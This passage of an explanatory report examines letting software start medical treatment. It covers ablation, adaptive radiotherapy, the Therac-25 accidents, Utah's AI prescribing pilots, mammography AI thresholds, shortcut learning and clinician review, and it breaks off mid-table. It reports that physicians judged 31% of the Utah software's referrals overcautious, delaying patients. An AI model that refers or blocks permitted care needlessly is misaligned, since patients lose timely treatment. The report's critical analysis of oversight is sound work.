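People still decide whether ablation suits a particular woman, and that decision matters most for safety. The person treating her has to see the whole abnormal area, check that it doesn't extend into the cervical canal and make sure nothing looks like invasive cancer. Ablating an invasive cancer would burn the surface and leave the tumour growing underneath, with no tissue for a pathologist to examine. In the South African project, a nurse examined every woman before the HPV test and found conditions of concern in 55, including four with signs that suggested cancer. A program that recommended ablation from the virus type and a risk score would need to identify those four women. The PAVE protocol describes its program as assisting visual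 evaluation, and a trained person performs the treatment.

The consequences of a wrong decision appear late or never. In Honduras, Slavkovsky, Bansil and colleagues re-examined women a year after treatment to see whether precancer was still there (*Health Outcomes at 1 Year After Thermal Ablation for Cervical Precancer*, 2020). A treated woman who never had precancer will also look healthy at that point, so researchers can count such women only by taking tissue before treatment. In a project in Cameroon, researchers took a biopsy from every HPV-positive woman, choosing a random spot if they saw no abnormality (*Resource‐Adapted Triage Strategies for Women Testing HPV Positive With Self‐Collected Vaginal Samples*).

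Programmes accept these errors because ablation does little lasting harm, with the cervix usually healing within weeks, and because many of the women would otherwise get no treatment. Neither reason would apply to a mastectomy in a city with a cancer hospital, since removing a breast is permanent and treatment is available there.

### Radiotherapy planned on the day

The possible harm is much larger in radiotherapy. Before a course of treatment, clinicians outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan, and software calculates beams that give the tumour a high dose and spare the organs. The patient then returns for many sessions, and the plan never fits perfectly because the anatomy can change between them, for example when the bladder is fuller than it was the day before.

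In online adaptive radiotherapy, the machine takes a new scan while the patient lies on the treatment table. Software outlines the organs and calculates a new plan within minutes. Before any radiation is delivered, a clinician corrects the outlines, compares the new plan with the original and approves one of them, and the team checks the approved plan.

Clinicians often correct the software. In *Varian Ethos online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer*, Byrne, Archibald-Heeren and colleagues (2022) studied 182 simulated and 184 real sessions with Ethos, a commercial system made by Varian. Of the outlines that the AI drew for organs near the target, 11% needed no change, 81% needed minor edits and the other 8% had larger errors. The clinicians preferred the new plan to the original in 95% of sessions.

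These figures do not measure how many patients the uncorrected outlines would have harmed. Many minor edits probably made no difference to the dose, and a developer could reasonably argue that clinicians waste time on them. The 8% are the problem because the software's own quality figures may not expose them. If the software draws the bladder too small, it calculates the bladder's dose from that outline, so the plan appears to spare the bladder while the beam passes through the part the outline leaves out. Finding the mistake requires a person to look at the scan, or a second program that doesn't make the same errors.

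Dividing the treatment into sessions gives some protection against a single badly planned day, which affects only a twentieth of the dose in a 20-session course. But an error the software repeats every day affects the whole dose, and damage to the bowel or bladder may take months or years to appear.

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or make X-rays by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. In Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The software was still setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds, and did not register the correction.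 The machine then fired with the wrong combination of settings, and the patient received roughly a hundred times the intended dose.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Operators saw error messages many times a day and could clear most of them with one key, so the operator treating the patient pressed it, and the machine fired the beam again. The manufacturer initially told hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

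An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same programming error but had not hurt anyone, because separate electrical circuits blocked the beam whenever the settings did not match. The designers of the Therac-25 left those circuits out and relied on software instead. The Therac-25 overdosed patients even though its software did not choose their treatments. A system that did choose treatments would need a similar independent limit that works even if everything the software computes is wrong.

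### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone furthest in letting software prescribe drugs. A 2024 law allows the state to suspend certain rules so that companies can test AI products. In January 2026, Doctronic began a pilot in which software renews existing prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow such renewals, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

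The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how software renews prescriptions. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The software is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

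Physicians reduce their oversight in stages. For the first 250 patients, they check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can send it to a physician at any time.

Renewing a prescription is a small step because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it, but some of the 192 drugs on the original list are much riskier than others. The list includes vitamins and laxatives, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms and can also cause them. The right dose of apixaban depends partly on how well the kidneys work. A patient whose kidneys are failing may feel fine and answer every question honestly,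 so the software would need a blood test result to detect the problem.

In the first five months of Utah's pilot, the software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician, according to state data reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

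For every 1,000 requests, then, the software would renew 720 prescriptions, including about 65 for which a physician would have wanted to know more first. It would also delay about 87 patients unnecessarily. Those delays can cause harm too, because a patient who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke. According to the company's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are at least partly short of primary care physicians.

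It is hard to tell whether 65 questionable renewals is a lot. The State of Utah claims in its slides that the reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. If so, a second physician might have questioned as many of the first one's renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after the launch, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. But the physicians judged each case from information the software had collected, so they would probably have missed anything important it failed to ask about. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, adds that the figures rest on a limited number of cases and on reports from physicians in the programme.

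The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician still approved every renewal, but that is true only of the first stage. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In the last stage, a monthly sample of 5% to 10% would include only about three to six of the 65 questionable renewals, and the review would happen after the patients had received their drugs.

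The pilot was still in its first stage in October 2026, according to Origo. That stage was meant for 250 patients, so either few people have used the service or the state has kept it going longer than planned. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the software should have access to patients' health records, and the state has since tightened its requirements on record access. The state has also removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

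### A first prescription from a photograph

Since 5 October 2026, a newer Utah pilot has let adults in the state with mild to moderate acne photograph their faces with an app from Nolla Health, a New York company. The app scores the severity of the acne from five angles and selects a drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Unlike Doctronic's software, it can write a first prescription.

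In the first stage, which HealthDay says covers 100 patients, two physicians check each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the software will send prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, and a physician will review them weekly. In that second stage, an image will lead to treatment for one mild disease before any clinician has looked at the case.

The possible harm is small because the app can choose only from eight creams and gels. Their usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see and respond to by stopping treatment. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, told KPCW that officials consider acne common and comparatively low-risk (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). But the app could mistake another skin disease for acne, and doctors usually avoid retinoids, a common class of acne cream, in pregnancy.

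To reach the next stage, the app must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stops", the reasons a patient must not have the drug. Doctronic's software, with 91% agreement on renewals, would not meet the 95% requirement. If doctors agree with each other no more than 91% of the time, another doctor might not meet it either, though agreement may be easier to reach on acne than on renewals.

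Even if the app misses no hard stops, a test of 100 patients doesn't prove much. If ten of them have a hard stop and the app catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The test is adequate for acne cream, where a miss usually results in a sore face. A company that wanted to prescribe a dangerous drug would have to test far more patients who should not receive it.

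Utah's approach could spread gradually to such drugs. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford professor Michelle Mello warns of scope creep, in which a company substantially changes an accepted product without the same scrutiny. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months, though with a different company and a new review. The state seems to have learned from the earlier dispute, since a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the checks on Nolla's prescriptions.

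A federal bill, H.R. 238, goes further and would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. Representative David Schweikert introduced it in January 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It is not yet law, although *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts it with the Utah pilot as authorising AI to prescribe.

### A hospital trial with a veto

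LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. It was run at a Chinese hospital for blood diseases, in patients who had received a transplant of blood-forming cells. After such a transplant, the donor's immune cells can attack the patient's body, a condition called graft-versus-host disease. Before the trial, 16% of adults and 24% of children at this hospital developed a severe form within 100 days of their transplant. Drugs that suppress the immune system can help prevent the disease but make infections more likely, so doctors would like to give them only to patients at high risk.

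In *Autonomous artificial intelligence prescribing a drug to prevent severe acute graft-versus-host disease*, Chen, Cao and colleagues describe their algorithm, daGOAT, as a "conditional autonomous AI agent". It tracks each patient's measurements and prescribes the preventive drug if the risk of severe disease becomes high, though physicians could veto the prescription. *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* reports that daGOAT uses more than 140 variables, and that most physicians and patients let it prescribe although they were free to change or decline its choice.

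Because the trial's physicians could veto its prescriptions, daGOAT is close to Level II of the American Medical Association's scheme. They accepted most prescriptions, but they worked with the team that built the algorithm. The high acceptance rate also does not show whether they agreed with the prescriptions or had no way to weigh 140 variables themselves.

The trial also monitored patients more closely than Utah's pilots do. Transplant patients have frequent blood tests and see staff every day, so someone would probably notice an infection or a falling blood count quickly.

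### What prescribers think

A survey by LaRocco and colleagues suggests that most American clinicians do not want software to prescribe without their approval. The researchers asked 136 prescribers, three quarters of them physicians, whether they supported AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. The table gives the share in favour.

| | Patients without complex conditions | Medically complex patients |
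|---|---|---|
| New prescription, low-risk or high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| Refill, high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| Refill, low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |

Most respondents (86%) already used AI at work. Their reasons included blame for mistakes, which many feared would fall on them. One respondent noted that refill requests show a clinic how often a patient comes in and when she is due for a check. The clinic would lose that reminder if software handled the requests on its own.

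The sample is small and came mostly from one university hospital system, so its results cannot be generalised to all American prescribers. Even if the sample were random, the true figure behind the 23.5% could be anywhere from about 16% to 31%. LaRocco and colleagues think their results are probably skewed towards negative views, because the topic is polarising and people with strong views are more likely to respond. Prescribers also have an interest in keeping the right to prescribe.

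None of this would turn 5% into a majority, however. The survey is good evidence that people expected to work with software that starts drugs would resist it, but it is weak evidence about safety because the respondents were giving opinions about imagined systems. Two thirds of them would not permit AI prescribing without a way to send uncertain cases to a clinician, which both Utah pilots have in some form.

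### Conditions for automatic treatment

Defibrillators and insulin pumps work without a clinician's order because each measures what it treats and measures it again soon after acting. Each also limits how much treatment it gives at once. They can act when no clinician could, such as when a defibrillator in an airport delivers a shock within minutes or a pump adjusts insulin every few minutes through the night.

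Other treatments meet only some of these conditions. Ablation gives no useful feedback, but it does little harm and replaces a second visit that might never happen. Acne cream saves little time, but the patient can see a bad reaction and stop. Adaptive radiotherapy can do serious harm that appears years later, and it is the one for which clinicians still approve every dose. This pattern makes sense because mistakes that are harder to notice and undo are more important to prevent, though it may simply reflect caution by regulators and hospitals.

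The table applies the same questions to three treatments that a breast imaging system might start.

| Treatment | Largest single step | When a needless treatment would show | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin from a pump | A small, capped dose | Within an hour or so | Yes, usually with sugar |
| Thermal ablation | One treatment of the cervical surface | Never, without a biopsy | No, but the tissue heals |
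| Acne cream | One cream or gel | Days or weeks, if it irritates | Usually, by stopping |
| Breast surgery | Removal of a lump or a breast | Days later, under the microscope | No |
| Chemotherapy | One cycle | Never, if surgeons have already removed the tumour | No, though many side effects pass |
| Preventive drug | One daily tablet | Never, for an individual | Partly, by stopping |

Surgery is the treatment least suited to being given without a clinician's order. The system could not start with a small amount and watch the effect, because one operation is the whole treatment. A pathologist could identify a needless operation only after it had happened. Automation would also save little time, since a surgeon has to be there anyway and can examine the woman first. Waiting a few days for that examination rarely changes the outcome of breast cancer.

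Software cannot start chemotherapy from an image alone, because the choice of drugs depends on features that must be tested in a tissue sample, such as whether hormones make the tumour grow. Once treatment has begun, software has more information to use. Patients have a blood test before each cycle, and doctors delay or reduce the next dose if white blood cells have fallen too far. If the patient has chemotherapy before surgery, scans can also show within weeks whether the tumour is shrinking. Software that adjusted doses within limits set by an oncologist would work a little like an insulin pump, but a wrong dose could be fatal before the next test.

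Preventive drugs are the most plausible candidates for treatment without a clinician's order. If a chest scan showed calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of a raised risk of heart attack, software could prescribe a statin, which lowers cholesterol. Statins are cheap and rarely have serious side effects, and a blood test a few weeks later would show whether the drug was lowering cholesterol. A pharmacist would see the prescription, and the patient would decide each day whether to take the tablet. Doctronic's software may already renew several statins.

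Tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer, is a harder case. It can cause blood clots and cancer of the womb, and no simple test can show whether it is protecting a particular woman. Stopping the drug would not reverse a clot in her lungs. A system that prescribed tamoxifen from a mammogram would also need information that the image doesn't contain, including whether she had ever had a clot or might become pregnant.

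To find out whether prescribing either drug this way does more good than harm, a health service could have the software offer the drug to a random half of the people whose scores lie just above the threshold, then count heart attacks, cancers and clots in both halves. That would take years, and the software could keep applying a faulty rule to new patients in the meantime, so the service would need to limit how many people it could treat before the first results came in.

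## How errors enter the pipeline and spread

A fixed rule for recalling or treating patients can go wrong when the images it relies on change. The breast screening service around Aberdeen, in Scotland, had five mammography machines of the same make and model. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial program that scores mammograms for signs of cancer, on 55,916 of the service's examinations from 2016 to 2019. Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at the cut-off its maker had chosen beforehand, compared with the 5.0% that human readers had recalled.

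The maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, then used some of the Aberdeen images to choose a better cut-off. At this setting, Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the machines, and the researchers traced the jumps to an upgrade of the machines' software. Mia would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% after it. Mia had not changed, and the human first reader's recall rate stayed about the same. Kheiron had to set one cut-off for the old machine software (0.27) and another for the new (0.43). Mia's overall recall rate was then 13.0%, still more than twice the first reader's.

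People may not notice such a change by looking at the images. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) mentions an upgrade, possibly the same one, that altered the sharpness of mammograms in a way that was hardly visible. An AI reader then recalled about four times as many cases as before.

A jump in recalls is easy to detect because the clinics fill up. If an upgrade lowered the scores instead, the clinics would be quieter, and the missed tumours would appear as interval cancers over the following years.

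### One cut-off for different machines

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found low scores of this kind in a Swiss screening programme. They ran the program ProFound AI on 22,673 stored examinations from three types of machine. They used Youden's J to choose one cut-off for all the machines, 23 on a scale from 0 to 100, and then a separate cut-off for each type.

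| Machine | Examinations flagged at the shared cut-off | Screen-detected cancers missed at the shared cut-off | Machine's own cut-off | Screen-detected cancers missed at its own cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8 of 33 |

With the same cut-off for all machines, the software missed more than a third of the cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images. Reporting only its overall sensitivity of 83.8% would have hidden this problem. Giving the Philips machine its own cut-off helped only a little. The miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 33 cancers, but scores from the Philips machine were clearly lower, by about ten points, than those from the other machines, even after adjustment for age and breast density.

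Blum and colleagues suspect that the developers trained the software on too few Philips images. Its maker, iCAD, had licensed it for all three machines, and the screening programme was initially unaware of the difference in accuracy between them. If the software had been making the decisions, a woman's chance of a correct result would have depended on which machine her local site owned.

A cut-off can also become outdated. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 test of Google's mammography system at 12 London sites, in which the system's results did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had chosen the cut-off using images from 2016. At the two services that ran the sites, the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.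 After about two weeks the researchers raised the cut-off, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

Developers cannot easily avoid this by training on newer images. Ideally, they would label a mammogram normal only if the woman's next screening is normal too, which in Britain means waiting three years. Hospitals keep upgrading and replacing their machines in the meantime. When Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British machines, they found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its software. One centre appeared to have image processing that no other centre used.

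### Missing images and wrong records

Some images never reach the software. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a 2023 trial in Aberdeen in which images from 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, were not sent because an old coding error ended the mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes without activity. The software rejected another 1,260 examinations under its exclusion rules.

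Human readers saw all these images, so the women came to no harm. In an automated path, the outcome would depend on how the next program handled a missing score. If it sent an all-clear to everyone who was not on the recall list, 4,992 women would get a reassuring letter about unexamined images. At the cancer rate in that group, about 50 of them would have cancer. A programme can prevent this by sending every case without a score to a person, but someone has to plan for it in advance.

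A quality check such as IDx-DR's will reject a blurred photograph but not a sharp photograph of the wrong patient. Suppose a labelling fault swaps the images of two women at random. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, about 99 of every 100 swaps involve two healthy women, and usually nobody notices. When one of the women has cancer, she gets a false all-clear and the other is recalled for a tumour she doesn't have. A biopsy would protect the recalled woman, because it takes a new sample from her own body, but no later step would protect the woman with cancer.

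Missing history can be harder to spot than a missing image. If a woman's record mentions no blood clots, she may never have had one, or nobody may have asked her. A program that prescribed tamoxifen would have to treat these two cases differently, but many records do not distinguish them.

Someone could also introduce errors deliberately. Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues showed in 2019 that altered CT scans could mislead both radiologists and detection software about lung cancer. A criminal might tamper with images or records to harm a patient or extort money from a hospital. The danger is greater in an automated pipeline, because no clinician compares the scan with the person in the room and changing one shared setting could affect every patient. Hospitals can reduce the risk by limiting access and by checking that images and settings have not changed since an authorised person or machine saved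 them.

### Learning the wrong signs

A model can misread even a good image of the right patient if it has learned to rely on the wrong part of the image. Training rewards a model for predicting the labels, whatever clues it uses. If one hospital's images come mostly from sick people, the markings that hospital puts on them become good predictors of disease. Relying on such clues instead of signs of the disease itself is called shortcut learning.

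*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), by John Zech and colleagues, was an early demonstration that a model can perform worse at a hospital outside its training data. The team combined X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about 1% did. A network could identify which hospital an image came from almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that staff place beside the patient. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would give an AUC of 0.86 without examining the lungs. The pneumonia model trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two places and 0.82 on images from a hospital in Indiana.

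Shortcuts are especially dangerous if the software is supposed to start treatment. A collapsed lung often needs a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and many X-rays of collapsed lungs show patients who already have one. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model for this condition in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020). The model performed better on patients whom doctors had already treated with a drain (AUC 0.94) than on those without one (AUC 0.77).

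Newer and larger models still have trouble with images from unfamiliar hospitals. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (Muneer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that developers train on huge, varied collections of images and then adapt to particular tasks. It reports that their accuracy in classifying disease often falls significantly on images from outside sources. Shortcuts could cause this fall, but so could differences in machines and patients. To learn whether a model uses a particular shortcut, researchers have to test for it, for example by covering the markers or by looking only at patients without a drain.

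### Unequal errors

A model with good average accuracy can still fail some groups of patients more often than others. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (2021), Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues studied underdiagnosis, in which a model reports no disease in someone who has it. This happened more often to women, Black patients, young patients and people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for those with low incomes. The rates were often higher still for people in two of these groups.

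Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker replied in 2022 that the data alone could produce such gaps. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and it might have made more mistakes for some groups than for others. Disease was also more common in some groups. The effect on an untreated patient is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause, because a model designed to be fairer would still learn the errors in its training labels.

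The evidence on recent models is mixed. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that newer chest X-ray models underdiagnosed disadvantaged groups more than radiologists did, with particularly high rates for Black women. Kelly and colleagues compared Google's mammography system with human first readers on 115,973 stored examinations and found no systematic disadvantage by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density.

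However, some of their groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. At the average cancer rate, only about 20 of the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity would have cancer. In this group, the software's sensitivity was 5 percentage points lower than the first reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference. A screening service could collect enough cases to narrow this range, but only by using the software on many more women from a group in which it may miss more cancers than the first reader does.

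Some inequality between patients comes from differences in their bodies. In Norwegian data from Bergan and colleagues, where radiologists read all the images, interval cancers occurred in 0.4 of every 1,000 examinations of women with the least dense breasts and 4.1 of every 1,000 examinations of those with the densest. Both groups received the same all-clear, but a cancer was about ten times as likely to follow it in women with the densest breasts.

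### Why a chain fails more often than its parts

These errors add up along the path. Take 1,000 people with a treatable cancer, and suppose the following shares get through each step:

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The programme invites them on time | 98% | 980 |
| The software receives a usable image of the right person | 97% | 951 |
| The software flags the image | 85% | 808 |
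| The biopsy samples the tumour | 97% | 784 |
| The treatment suits the patient | 95% | 745 |

Four of the five steps work at least 95% of the time, yet a quarter of the patients do not get suitable treatment. Better reading software could not help all of them, because even perfect software would raise the number who get suitable treatment only to 876.

By contrast, each confirming step removes some false alarms, so a long chain of steps protects healthy people better than sick ones.

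Developers cannot get the figures in such a table by testing each program separately. IDx-DR, for instance, missed more disease when novices took the photographs than it had on a laboratory dataset. A program tested on clean inputs generally does worse when its input is another program's mistake.

### When two readers make the same mistake

Double reading is the usual protection against missed cancers. If each reader misses 20% of cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 4%, but if they miss exactly the same cancers, the second reading will not catch any more.

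Radiologists and software miss some of the same cancers. The Norwegian examinations included 883 cancers, of which the radiologists missed 195, counting every interval cancer as a miss. Software that flagged only the examinations with the highest score would have missed 179. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, about 40 cancers would be in both, but 108 were. Part of this overlap is unavoidable, because some of the tumours grew after the examination and no reader could have seen them.

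A radiologist paired with software may still do better than two radiologists. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with Google's system. The radiologist and software found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that two humans had found. One possible reason is that in four of the five services, the second human reader could see the first one's opinion, so the two human readings were not independent.

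An automated path would lose this advantage. A developer could add a second program as a check, but programs trained on similar images and on labels from similar radiologists may well make the same errors. Running the same program twice on the same image would not catch any errors.

### One bad reader and one bad threshold

Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, and her eyesight worsens until she misses an extra tenth of the cancers. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, she misses three more cancers a year, and the second reader catches some of those. If a badly chosen threshold has the same effect on a million women, the programme misses 600 more cancers. A shared threshold also removes the variation among radiologists that softens the effect of errors, since one who recalls too few women may work beside one who recalls too many.

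In one respect, the software's mistake is easier to correct than a radiologist's. The programme can run every stored image again with a better threshold and contact the affected women within days, whereas colleagues would have to reread a radiologist's entire past year of work. But someone must first discover the software's mistake and know what it should have done.

### The English invitation failure

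On 2 May 2018, the British health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that since 2009 a computer algorithm had failed to invite an estimated 450,000 women in England to their final breast screening. Cancer Research UK's *450000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018) repeated the official estimate that the failure had shortened the lives of 135 to 270 women. Two days later, Hiom (2018) called for reassurance instead of "misleading statistics" in *Breast screening error*, a post for the same charity.

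The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found no large-scale failure of an algorithm, although the case had looked like an unchecked rule failing across a whole population. The software had broadly worked as intended. It selected women by year of birth, in local groups, every three years, so each woman's last invitation came in the year she turned 68, 69 or 70. In November 2013, officials produced a contract document which said that screening should continue until women "reach the age of 71". The review found no sign that anyone had meant to change the policy, and nobody changed the software.

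Public Health England, which oversaw the programme's quality, later investigated some odd invitation data, compared the software with this document and concluded that the software was at fault. It did not fully consider advice from its own quality team and from researchers that the system had always worked this way.

The estimate of how many women were affected then kept falling. The 450,000 was the highest possible figure and included women who had moved or died. The estimate fell to 195,565 in June (174,000 according to the National Audit Office, 2019) and later to about 122,000. Most of these women were on the list only because of the 2013 document, and around half of that group had reached the end of screening before the document took effect. The Jersey Evening Post quotes the review as saying up to 67,000 may have missed a last invitation, which presumably treats the document as binding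 from the date it took effect. Under the programme's older rules, the review put the number at around 5,000 over nine years.

Those 5,000 were real errors with ordinary causes. Staff had to type the same details into two systems and sometimes typed them wrongly. Delays at some screening units pushed women past the age limit before their turn came. A third cause was a small fault in an algorithm for AgeX, a trial that offered extra screening to randomly chosen women outside the usual ages. If a unit screened a group of women in December 2015 and January 2016 but entered 2016 as the date, the algorithm could treat a woman of 69 as too old for routine screening and randomly exclude her. In 2009, the company that maintained the software had asked about this date, and the official in charge had told it to carry on.

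Nobody noticed for years, partly because a woman who doesn't receive a letter has no reason to complain. The women who were missed were also too few to show up in the programme's annual figures, and officials had no national data on individual invitations until 2016. When Scotland checked its own programme after the announcement, it found that 1,762 women had not received their last invitation because of accumulated delays.

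The case shows why it is important to write down what a system is meant to do. The invitation rule was far simpler than a neural network, and people could read its code, but the responsible agency still misunderstood it for months. Tens of thousands of women received an alarming letter about an appointment they had probably never been due.

### Cleared patients and the next training set

Errors could also go unnoticed in programmes that clear mammograms automatically, because a woman wrongly given the all-clear might not find out until her next screening, which in England is three years later. After two years, a programme that cleared half a million women a year would have cleared a million, with no more than two years of results for any of them.

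Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system had a sensitivity of 91.3% for cancers found at screening. When they also counted cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months, its sensitivity was 54.1% and the first human reader's was 43.7%. Some of the later tumours did not exist when the women had their mammograms. But the system had flagged about a quarter of the women with later cancers, roughly 280, all of whom a study that stopped at the screening visit would have counted as false alarms. In more than half of those cases, it had marked the exact place where the tumour was later found.

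The same gap affects training. Ordinary records already list some women with missed cancers as healthy. If software decides who has further tests, its own misses will produce these wrong labels, and developers may use them to train the next version.

Suppose that 1,000 screened women have cancer, and 100 of the cancers are of a faint type. The software misses 80 of the faint cancers and detects the other 920 cancers. By the time of retraining, 50 of the 80 missed cancers have been found, but the records still list the other 30 women as healthy. The next version is trained on 30 images of faint tumours labelled "healthy", so it may give such tumours lower scores than before and miss more of them.

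Testing the new version on the same records would not reveal the problem. The old version missed 80 of 1,000 cancers, or 8%, but the records show only 970 cancers and 50 misses, or 5%. If the new version clears the 30 mislabelled women again, the test counts that as 30 correct answers. While radiologists still read every image, they find some of the faint tumours immediately and supply labels that do not depend on the software. Once they stop, measured accuracy can improve from one version to the next while the software misses more cancers.

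## What clinician review catches and what it misses

Reviewing every case is worth a clinician's time only if she has information the software lacks, notices something it failed to detect, or stops an action it should not take.

### What a reviewer can add

Radiologists compare a new image with older ones. A dense patch that has looked the same for six years is probably harmless, but a new one is suspicious. Software can make this comparison too, and Vara's does if it has the earlier mammograms. If those are still at another hospital, a radiologist can ask for them, though a busy one may not.

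Symptoms and medical history can change what an image means. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cloudy area on a chest X-ray. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while the lack of one makes cancer more likely. They asked 227 radiologists to assess X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, sometimes with the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists did better with this information. Software could use it too, but CheXpert, the program in the experiment, was trained only on X-rays. Privacy rules make histories harder to collect for training, because someone has to check clinical notes by hand for identifying details. In breast screening, history probably adds less, since most women have no symptoms.

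A radiologist may also notice a disease that nobody was looking for. *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 radiologists at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich about their trust in AI. One example from the interviews is a rectal cancer visible on a prostate scan, which a program built for prostate cancer could miss. A hospital could run several programs on the same scan, but each would find only the kinds of disease its developers had designed it to find. Radiologists also often miss things they aren't looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. About 83% failed to notice a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted into the last scan, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule.

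Finally, a clinician can refuse an unsuitable treatment. Rahmim, Bayasi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging* that changes in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, affect the choice of further treatment for prostate cancer. A program that receives only scans could not take these changes into account. A hospital could easily give it the blood results and rules about when to withhold a drug. It would be harder to supply what a doctor learns by meeting the patient, for instance that he has become frail or changed his mind.

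Doctors don't always notice an AI system's mistakes, even when they can see the results of treatment. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute gave physicians an AI system that wrongly classified some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a drug and others as not. Both groups responded equally to the drug, but the physicians struggled to learn this from treating them and seeing the results.

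### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten were right, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

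| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
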